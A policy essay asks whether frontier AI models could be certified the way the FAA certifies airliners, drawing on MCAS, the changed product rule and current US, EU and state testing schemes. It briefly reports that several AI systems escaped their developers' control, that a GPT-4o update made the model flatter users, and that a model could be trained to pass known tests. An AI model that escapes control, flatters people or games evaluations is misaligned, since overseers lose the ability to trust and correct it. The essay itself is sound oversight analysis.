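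One of the other sources for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can fail a company against this standard but not a model, because it covers management procedures and does not say what a model may or may not be able to do.

In a statement of its policy aims, OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on standards for frontier AI, with or without government support. Industry bodies also produced DO-178 and much of the other technical material aircraft engineers rely on, so industry involvement is not a defect in itself. But the FAA decides whether to accept their methods, and it can still find that a particular aircraft does not comply.

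#### Safety cases

OpenAI turned to another method, the safety case, in 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and explains why the evidence supports each. British authorities formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. The method suits a new technology because the regulator can set a goal without writing detailed rules, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal.

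OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody fully anticipated.

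Specialists in older industries have a more basic complaint. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the safety cases that AI researchers had proposed and found that most concentrated on the moment of release, typically arguing that a model was safe to deploy because tests had not found it doing anything dangerous. They point out that in aerospace a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The arithmetic of failure-free hours supports them, since tests without failures provide little evidence about rare events.

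In one published template, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test evidence, with no argument for why those tests were enough. Boeing's analysis of MCAS had a similar gap, because it treated four seconds as a realistic reaction time without evidence about ordinary airline pilots.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by starting with training, when engineers can still change the model. They also cover how the company should investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. A developer could use them to explain why it trained a model in a certain way and what would make it stop.

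Whether a model can fail a safety case depends on who reviews it. At OpenAI, a model has to pass an internal safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short, 日本時事新聞 reported. The model can therefore fail, but the people who can fail it work for its developer or sit on a committee of its board. Two competent reviewers might also disagree about whether an argument is convincing, but they could hardly disagree about whether a twin-engine airliner had climbed at a gradient of 1.2 percent. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that nobody expects to be rejected.

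### Aviation also began without settled rules

Supporters of certification can reply that aviation did not start with section 25.1309 either. Congress gave federal officials the power to certify aircraft in 1926, and they issued the first type certificate the next year. The FAA did not attach probabilities to system failures until 1982, when the 737 had been in service for more than a decade. An earlier wording of the rule, which still appears in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required designers to prevent hazards to the aircraft if equipment malfunctioned or failed. The FAA made "hazardous" a separate category in the rule only in 2024.

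The history of aircraft certification suggests that regulators need not wait until they can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. American officials certified aircraft for more than 50 years without numerical probabilities of failure in their guidance. They relied on engineering judgement and on simple principles, including the assumption that any single part might fail.

Aircraft certification is less helpful on the problem of measurement. An early aircraft inspector could calculate the load on a wing and test a sample until it broke, which gave definite evidence about whether the wing would hold in flight. Tests of an AI model are not yet so closely connected to the harm they are meant to prevent. Salvador accepts much of this in *Certified Safe*, where his most urgent recommendations include better evaluation methods and early work on the conditions a model must meet before release.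 He treats both as preparation for an approval regime.

#### Special conditions and MCAS

The FAA also still regularly encounters unfamiliar technology and writes special conditions for it. An AI regulator could do the same, model by model, and build up a rulebook from experience. In June the FAA proposed turning its most frequent special conditions into general rules, which shows how that might happen. Some AI researchers have likewise suggested turning successful safety-case arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would destroy the flexibility that makes safety cases useful, but a regulator that can refuse a product needs some fixed standards to treat companies alike.

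A special condition fills a gap in an existing rulebook. The FAA's special condition for the Boeing 787's batteries had to match the level of safety that Part 25 already required, and most of the aircraft still had to meet the ordinary rules. Frontier models have no established level of safety to match, and nearly every requirement would be a special condition, so the regulator would in effect have to write a new rulebook for each release.

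A regulator can recognise that something is new and still write a poor rule for it. The FAA wrote a special condition for the 787's batteries in 2007, but in January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

MCAS is a harder case for the reply, because Boeing's engineers did not regard it as novel and the FAA never wrote a rule for it. Section 25.1309 was already sufficient, because a catastrophic rating would have triggered its ban on single failures. But the rating depended on an assumption about pilots that turned out to be wrong, so having a mature rulebook did not help.

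The FAA has since strengthened that part of its guidance, after Congress instructed it in 2020 to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. Manufacturers should now verify that a crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. But the agency still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew's error, so assessing human behaviour still depends on expert judgement.

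This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because most of the harm a model could do depends on how people act. A customer might trust a wrong answer, an attacker might reword a request, or an employee might approve an agent's action without reading it. An AI regulator would therefore rely heavily on assumptions about human behavior, the kind that failed with MCAS, and would have fewer written rules to fall back on when an assumption was wrong.

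#### Rules an examiner could check now

Regulators could start with the safeguards around a model, because pass and fail are easier to define for them. OpenAI has built a central system that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. An outside examiner could time that, and could also check whether a training run has any route to the internet or whether a single fault would disable two safeguards.

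Aviation has a precedent for rules of this kind. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not work out meaningful probabilities for the failure of some cabin safety equipment. It exempted that equipment from section 25.1309's probability targets and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

Such rules would be most effective inside a developer's own data centres, which the company controls and can switch off. They would be less effective once millions of customers had connected the model to their own software, and would do almost nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download.

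## Does an AI model stay the same long enough to certify?

Aircraft designs change after certification too, and the FAA has long-standing rules for deciding how much of a modified design to examine again. AI products change more often and in more ways, but developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, so an examiner would have a fixed version to test. Certification is still difficult because the software around the weights keeps changing and the next model arrives within weeks or months.

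### How the FAA deals with a changed aircraft

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval to depart from a certified design, down to its drawings, materials and manufacturing processes, even to improve it.

How much approval a design change needs depends on its effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer can make minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted, without sending in data first. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify that it has complied. These definitions appear in *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

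The company that holds the type certificate can apply to amend it. Another company that wants to make a major change, such as installing a satellite antenna on an airliner, must apply for a supplemental type certificate and prove that its modification is safe. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the applicant needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost everything again.

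The FAA also uses section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, to decide whether an old design must meet newer safety rules. It strengthened this rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000).

The starting point is that a change, and every area it affects, must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. An applicant can use older rules in three situations:

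- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would add little to safety.

A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier design changes, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to split a large change into several small ones.

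Even a significant change does not require reassessing the whole design, as the FAA confirmed in a 2013 notice on *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. This saves a lot of work on parts that have performed well for years, but it depends on someone correctly identifying everything the change affects.

#### What the 737 MAX kept from older rules

Because Boeing applied for an amended certificate in 2012, it could use these exceptions. The MAX had to meet many rules much newer than the original 737, but the FAA excused it from parts of a newer standard on how an aircraft alerts its crew to problems. MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, later studied that decision for the FAA. It concluded that the exception was "a critical link" in the events that led to the crashes and in Boeing's decision to limit what it disclosed about MCAS, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing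 Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10*. The pilots in both crashes had to deal with several alarms at once.

Congress then closed this route for future aircraft. For applications made on or after December 27, 2020, the law bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design without a crew-alerting system that has certain functions (FAA, 2025). But Congress let the FAA approve two more versions of the MAX without one. In return, Boeing had to fit safety improvements to every MAX, including a third angle-of-attack sensor, according to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*. The FAA approved the first of those versions, the MAX 7, through another amended type certificate (FAA, 2026).

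The FAA is still revising the changed product rule. Congress told it in 2020 to make sure changed aircraft have an adequate certification basis, and an advisory committee sent it another 28 recommendations in July 2026. Many only define terms, including "significant change" and "affected area". An international group of aviation authorities had complained that one of the committee's earlier definitions was complex and imprecise, and the committee agreed that it could be simplified. The committee also wants the FAA to publish a standard method for finding every area a change affects and checking that none is missing, according to the *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

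An AI regulator would also have to decide which changes require a new assessment, with far less experience than aviation regulators have. The 737 MAX suggests that it should pay particular attention to changes that affect the assumptions behind a safety analysis, because Boeing's expansion of MCAS put the aircraft's safety analysis out of date without changing how the aircraft looked.

### What changes in an AI product

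Developers and their customers can change an AI product in at least six ways. The comparisons with aviation are approximate, because no regulator has yet had to classify these changes.

| Change | Example | Closest case in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer trains a larger model from scratch | A new type certificate |
| Further training of an existing model | The developer adjusts how the model answers medical questions | An amended type certificate |
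| New system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation | The developer tells the model to avoid a subject | A revised flight manual |
| New tools or agent software | The model gains a web browser and can run code | New equipment on an approved aircraft |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | A bank trains the model further on its own records | A supplemental type certificate |
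| Use inside the company before release | Staff use the model to write software | Test flights of a prototype |

Only the first, second and fifth rows involve new weights, but a change to the tools can matter more than a round of training. A model without internet access can explain how to break into a computer, but the same model with a browser and a way to run code may be able to break in. A certificate for the weights alone would not cover that difference.

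The amount of work that goes into a change is also a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. It intended them to improve the model's personality and helpfulness, but the April 2025 update made the model so eager to flatter and agree with people that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That update was major by the FAA's definition because it appreciably affected a characteristic relevant to safety. OpenAI's tests before the release had not shown this effect.

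An aircraft engineer can usually trace which systems a new part affects and limit re-examination to those. Further training adjusts weights that an AI model uses for many different tasks, so an examiner, like Salvador's proposed regulator, would have to test widely to learn which areas a change affected.

Developers' internal use of a model raises a different problem because it begins before there is a product to certify. The FAA issues experimental certificates for prototypes, which let a manufacturer fly an uncertified aircraft for research and testing but not carry paying passengers. A prototype airliner earns nothing before it is certified, whereas an AI model can write code or run experiments for its developer as soon as training finishes, so the developer has a strong reason to use it early. A regulator that copied the FAA would need an equivalent of the experimental certificate, with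 limits on what an unapproved model could access and do.

### How often new models appear

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. Google had already released four of its smaller, faster Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). In July, it had announced a plan to release new models and updates almost monthly, partly to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

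At that autumn's pace, Google would release about 15 models in six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act would allow between independent verifications. If each model needed an 11-month review, as the median new drug does, Google would have more than 25 models waiting when the first review ended.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a company's models differ in size and purpose and do not all replace one another. Google releases its most capable models less often. Fortune reported that Google's chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but that the company still had not released it in early September. A regulator that examined only the most capable models would therefore have fewer to review. It would still need a way to check that smaller models were not capable enough to need review too, since developers often train small models to imitate larger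 ones.

#### Frozen weights and moving names

The weights of most frontier models do not change between releases, even when customers talk to the models. The company may later train another version on those conversations, but that version is a separate file, which staff can test before anyone else uses it.

Developers often keep the same name through several versions, which makes the product look more changeable than it is. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Google had issued new preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. Google also lets customers request the latest version of a model family, so a program can switch to a different model without its owner doing anything. Customers who want stability can usually request a fixed version instead, until the developer retires it.

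A regulator could therefore certify a specific version of a model rather than every version released under the same name. In one respect this would be easier than certifying aircraft, because every exact copy of a model has the same weights, whereas each aircraft needs its own certificate because the factory may have built it slightly wrong. An examiner could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight changed. This would help catch a company that got one model approved and released another, if the examiner could also check what was running on the company's servers.

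The fingerprint would not cover the rest of the product. Many AI products search the web, read a customer's files or keep notes from earlier conversations, and this material affects what the model does. A developer can also change the system prompt or a safety filter in minutes. A useful certificate would have to describe the whole configuration, including the tools, the filters and the limits on what the model can access, and state how far each could change before the certificate lapsed.

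### When developers test a model again

Developers already decide under their own safety frameworks what to assess and when to reassess it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. An existing model needs a new assessment if a significant change in the conditions of its use, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. A smaller update needs one if it increases the model's capability much more than expected.

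This list covers most of the changes in the table and is in some ways broader than the FAA's, because it includes changes in how people use the product. The word "unexpectedly" is a weakness, because staff cannot know that an update has made a model much more capable until they have tested it. Every update therefore needs at least a quick check. The list also concerns dangerous capabilities, so an update that made a model flatter its users, as one to GPT-4o did, would not necessarily be covered.

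Anthropic used more measurable triggers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy then required a comprehensive assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A model counted as notably more capable if its performance on relevant tests corresponded to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It also counted once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The second trigger works like the FAA's duty to consider earlier design changes, since it catches a series of improvements that are each too small to prompt an assessment.

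In version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic moved to risk reports that cover its models together and appear every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. This approach suits a company whose models change often, and it is closer to the periodic audits that Brundage and colleagues want than to a type certificate.

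Under both frameworks the developer decides whether a change is significant. Boeing's engineers made a similar judgement when they concluded that MCAS was not "new or novel", but the FAA had the authority to disagree. An outside body that reviewed only the changes a developer had labelled significant would miss any significant change labelled minor. To catch those, it would need a record of every change or the right to inspect a sample of the ones the developer considered minor.

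### How aviation treats machine learning

Aviation regulators have had to consider the same question because manufacturers want to install machine learning on aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt.

The FAA expects to handle learned AI largely within its existing system. The designer shows that the fixed version is safe, and the FAA and the manufacturer then monitor it in service like any other equipment. The designer may use flight data to train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can issue updates, and it wants methods that keep the assurance effort proportionate to the revision.

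A system that learns in flight has no fixed versions to examine. The FAA therefore thinks assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. It treats this as a research topic.

By this definition most frontier models are learned AI. Their rapid replacement adds to a regulator's workload, which more staff and faster tests can reduce. Certifying a product with no fixed form would be harder. A fixed model can still become unsafe when the conditions around it change. The FAA requires designers to consider the whole range of conditions a system will meet, and departures from that range need attention even if the system is unchanged. For a general-purpose model, conditions change whenever an attacker publishes a new way around its safeguards.

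#### Europe and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was equally cautious in November 2025, when it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These do not allow a system to keep learning while it operates in a certified setting. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the manufacturer must train the system offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented process. The proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

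Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends its work to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

Engineers also need an agreed method of compliance. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for the industry, has been preparing one for machine learning, designated ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*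 page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

The first edition of the standard will cover only models that engineers train on labelled examples before installation and that do not adapt afterwards. Engineers may not use this edition for a function whose failure would be worse than "major". Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in part of its range, so even by that rating MCAS would have been too critical. The edition would also exclude frontier models, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The committee does not expect to finish even a study of what the standard would need to cover that method until June 2027.

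The FAA accepted a way to certify a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends efficient cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore its advice, so Collins and the FAA could try new kinds of evidence at little risk. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the project as proof that existing processes can handle such software. Cofer works for Collins, and the network is much narrower than a general-purpose model, but the case shows that a regulator can certify a fixed network without tracing the purpose of every weight.

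Bezzecchi and colleagues also point to an easily overlooked change, which is moving an unchanged model to different hardware or software. EASA's guidance requires an analysis of what to check again, because small differences in calculation could alter the model's behaviour. AI developers run the same model on several kinds of chip and regularly revise the software that runs it.

The FAA is concerned that the joint standard focuses too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on evidence about the finished one. Evidence about a finished model is more direct, but engineers have to gather it again for every version. Some evidence about a sound development process could carry over to the next release. A regulator that faced a new model every few weeks would probably have to rely on evidence about the process more than the FAA would like.

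### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a method for medical software that could reduce the number of reviews. Companies often want to retrain such software as they collect more data, and a new submission for each update would delay improvements that might help patients. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without returning to the FDA.

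In a plan, the company first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each, including the data it will use, the tests the new version must pass and how it will introduce the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If a new version fails its tests, the company cannot release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

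Suppose a program looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and promise that it will detect at least as many cases as before with no more false alarms. The FDA can judge that promise in advance because doctors can establish which patients had pneumonia. If the maker wanted the program to look for tumours as well, the maker would have to file a new submission.

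A plan of this kind would have helped with MCAS. If Boeing and the FAA had agreed on a limit to how far the software could move the stabilizer, the more powerful version would have exceeded it and needed another FAA review, whatever Boeing's engineers thought of the hazard. The limit would have worked only if Boeing had reported the change or the FAA had checked for it.

The developer of a general-purpose model could plan regular rounds of further training and commit to a set of tests before each update. The new version might have to refuse dangerous requests at least as reliably as the old one and stay below a stated score on tests of hacking or biological knowledge. The plan would keep the model's tools and the filters around it unchanged. Any update that went over a limit, added a tool or opened the model to fine-tuning would need a full review. The regulator would have to keep some tests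 private, because a developer that knew all of them could train the model to pass.

Intended use is the hardest requirement to transfer. The FDA can tell when an X-ray program has gone beyond its purpose, but a general-purpose model is meant to do almost anything a customer asks. The regulator would have to set limits by listing what the model must not be able to do, and Salvador concedes that the list might be incomplete. Tests chosen in advance would also miss side effects nobody had thought to look for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

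Change control plans could spare a regulator from reviewing most routine updates to an approved model. They would be easier still to write for narrower products built on that model, such as a system that summarises medical records, where the company can state the purpose and check the answers. A new frontier model would fit such a plan badly, because developers train it to exceed the last one and cannot say exactly what it will be able to do.

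## Can anyone outside the company test a model and refuse it?

Outside experts test many of the leading AI models, some of them before release. Most can do so only with the developer's agreement, and the US has no required approval for AI models comparable to the FAA's for airliners.

### Whose authority Boeing's staff used

The Boeing employees who accepted parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf were using power that belonged to the FAA. Section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*, lets the FAA's Administrator delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to a qualified private person. The Administrator can take that power back at any time, for any reason. Anyone affected by a delegate's decision can ask the Administrator to reconsider it. The Administrator can also reconsider a decision without being asked, and must change or reverse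 it if it is found to be unreasonable or unwarranted.

Congress narrowed this power in December 2020. If the failure of a feature on an airliner could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment, except for routine tasks. This rule would have covered MCAS, because Boeing rated its failure as hazardous in part of its range. The FAA would have had to examine the assumed four-second reaction time before it let Boeing's unit approve the stabilizer safety analysis. It might still have accepted the figure, which came from its own guidance.

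Under *49 USC 44709*, the FAA can reinspect an aircraft at any time, even after it has issued a certificate, and it can amend, suspend or revoke the certificate if safety requires it.

No federal agency has a general power to approve AI models, so a developer that assesses its own model is not using power that an agency delegated and could take back. The law left Anthropic to decide whether Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to release, and nobody could appeal its decision to an official. Critics who describe AI self-assessment as delegation gone too far therefore understate how much it differs from aircraft certification. Congress could respond to the 737 MAX crashes by limiting what the FAA delegates, but for AI it would first have to create a power to approve models.

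### What the FAA tests for itself

The manufacturer does most of the testing needed to certify a new airliner. It must carry out the flight tests the FAA considers necessary and report the results. FAA engineers review the reports and decide which tests to watch or repeat.

Once the FAA thinks the aircraft is ready, it authorises its own inspections and flights. Inspectors check that the test aircraft matches the drawings. FAA pilots and engineers then fly a selection of the tests in an aircraft that the manufacturer supplies, although the FAA can leave some of these flights to company pilots with delegated authority. The aircraft must also fly for at least 150 hours, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine, to show that its equipment works reliably.

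The FAA therefore depends on the applicant for the aircraft, most of the data and much of the expertise. But the applicant must allow any inspection or test the FAA considers necessary, and cannot sell the aircraft to airlines until the FAA is satisfied. The FAA's own test flights did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Its flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system did not.

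To match what an aviation regulator does, a government would need the right to demand evidence from an AI developer, the skill to check a sample of it and the power to refuse approval. It would not have to do all of the developer's testing itself. Checking a model is easier than checking an aircraft in one respect, because the examiner doesn't need a prototype worth tens of millions of dollars. With a login and enough computing power, an outside tester can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. But with only a login, the tester can see how the model responds to questions, not how the company trained it, what the company's monitoring software misses or what its own staff use the model for.

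### What the laws in force require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

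California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a company violates the law, including by breaking its own framework. But the state cannot block a model's release, and the law does not require an outsider to test the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee developers. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped the prohibition when they brought the law closer to California's. Even with the prohibition, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to challenge that judgement.

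The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

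The European Commission can refuse a frontier model, at least in Europe. Developers don't need its approval before release, so it must find a problem and then act on it. Its power is therefore more like the FAA's power to suspend a certificate than the FAA's power to withhold one. The Commission would also struggle to do anything about a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

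### What Washington has done without a statute

Federal law has no equivalent, but the Trump administration built a testing programme in 2026 and twice intervened in the release of particular models.

#### Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

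The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Crossing the threshold means that the government would like to examine a model, not that the model has failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that the programme could miss risks if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short.

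The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, as independent assessors. But the FAA also writes rules and decides whether an aircraft meets them. Boeing's main protection is that Part 25 is public, so its engineers can argue that the FAA has misapplied a rule. By contrast, the assessments under the order are classified, and officials share them with developers "as appropriate".

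Some of the tests have to stay private, but the government could still publish what it does with the results.

#### The framework nobody has published

On August 3 the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework that the order called for. It did not release the document or say what measures it would use or when testing would start, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

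The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. It first received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials are treating two companies alike, which was the danger Gadinis saw in an AI agency under the president's control.

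#### Two interventions in June

The order gave the government no way to stop a release, as the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted. The Commerce Department instead used export controls to impose the restriction on Fable 5 that Sexton criticises. Its instruction also covered the more capable Mythos 5, and it barred every foreign national from access, even inside the United States. That included some of Anthropic's own employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic cut off its other customers only to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

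The government did not publish its instruction or the legal basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department send a company a private letter requiring a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips to China, but never to restrict a product for all foreigners everywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers the mere use of a model.

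Export control was a clumsy substitute for a safety regulator's power. On its face, the instruction left Americans free to use a model that the government considered dangerous. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that it also kept the models from allied governments just when they needed them for cyber defence. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. A manufacturer can appeal the FAA's suspension of a certificate to the NTSB, but Anthropic had to negotiate. The department lifted the restriction on June 30 after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

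While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. It was formally a request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just watched officials take a competitor's best models off the market.

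These two cases show that the government can delay a model when it wants to. They may also have made its voluntary testing less attractive to developers. A cyber law specialist quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought inaccurate tests could lead to such drastic action. Boeing, by contrast, has to cooperate because it needs the certificate.

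#### The September accord

In September, after several AI systems had escaped their developers' control, the White House persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to sign a voluntary safety accord, which originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House announced that by December 31 each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By the end of January each is also to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

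The accord brings outside auditors into companies that might not otherwise have hired any. But each company hires its own auditors, so the accord doesn't solve the problem of independence that Brundage and colleagues left open. Trump described what he wanted as "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

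### The government's testers

CAISI, the main civilian tester of AI models in the United States, cannot demand access to a model or block its release. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic give NIST access to major new models before and after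 release.

Its staff are producing some of what a regulator would need. In November they published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI, through a partnership with CAISI, released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Better measurement makes it possible to set a standard, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is too much.

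CAISI is also small and politically vulnerable. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, even less than Sexton's figure and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the plan was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

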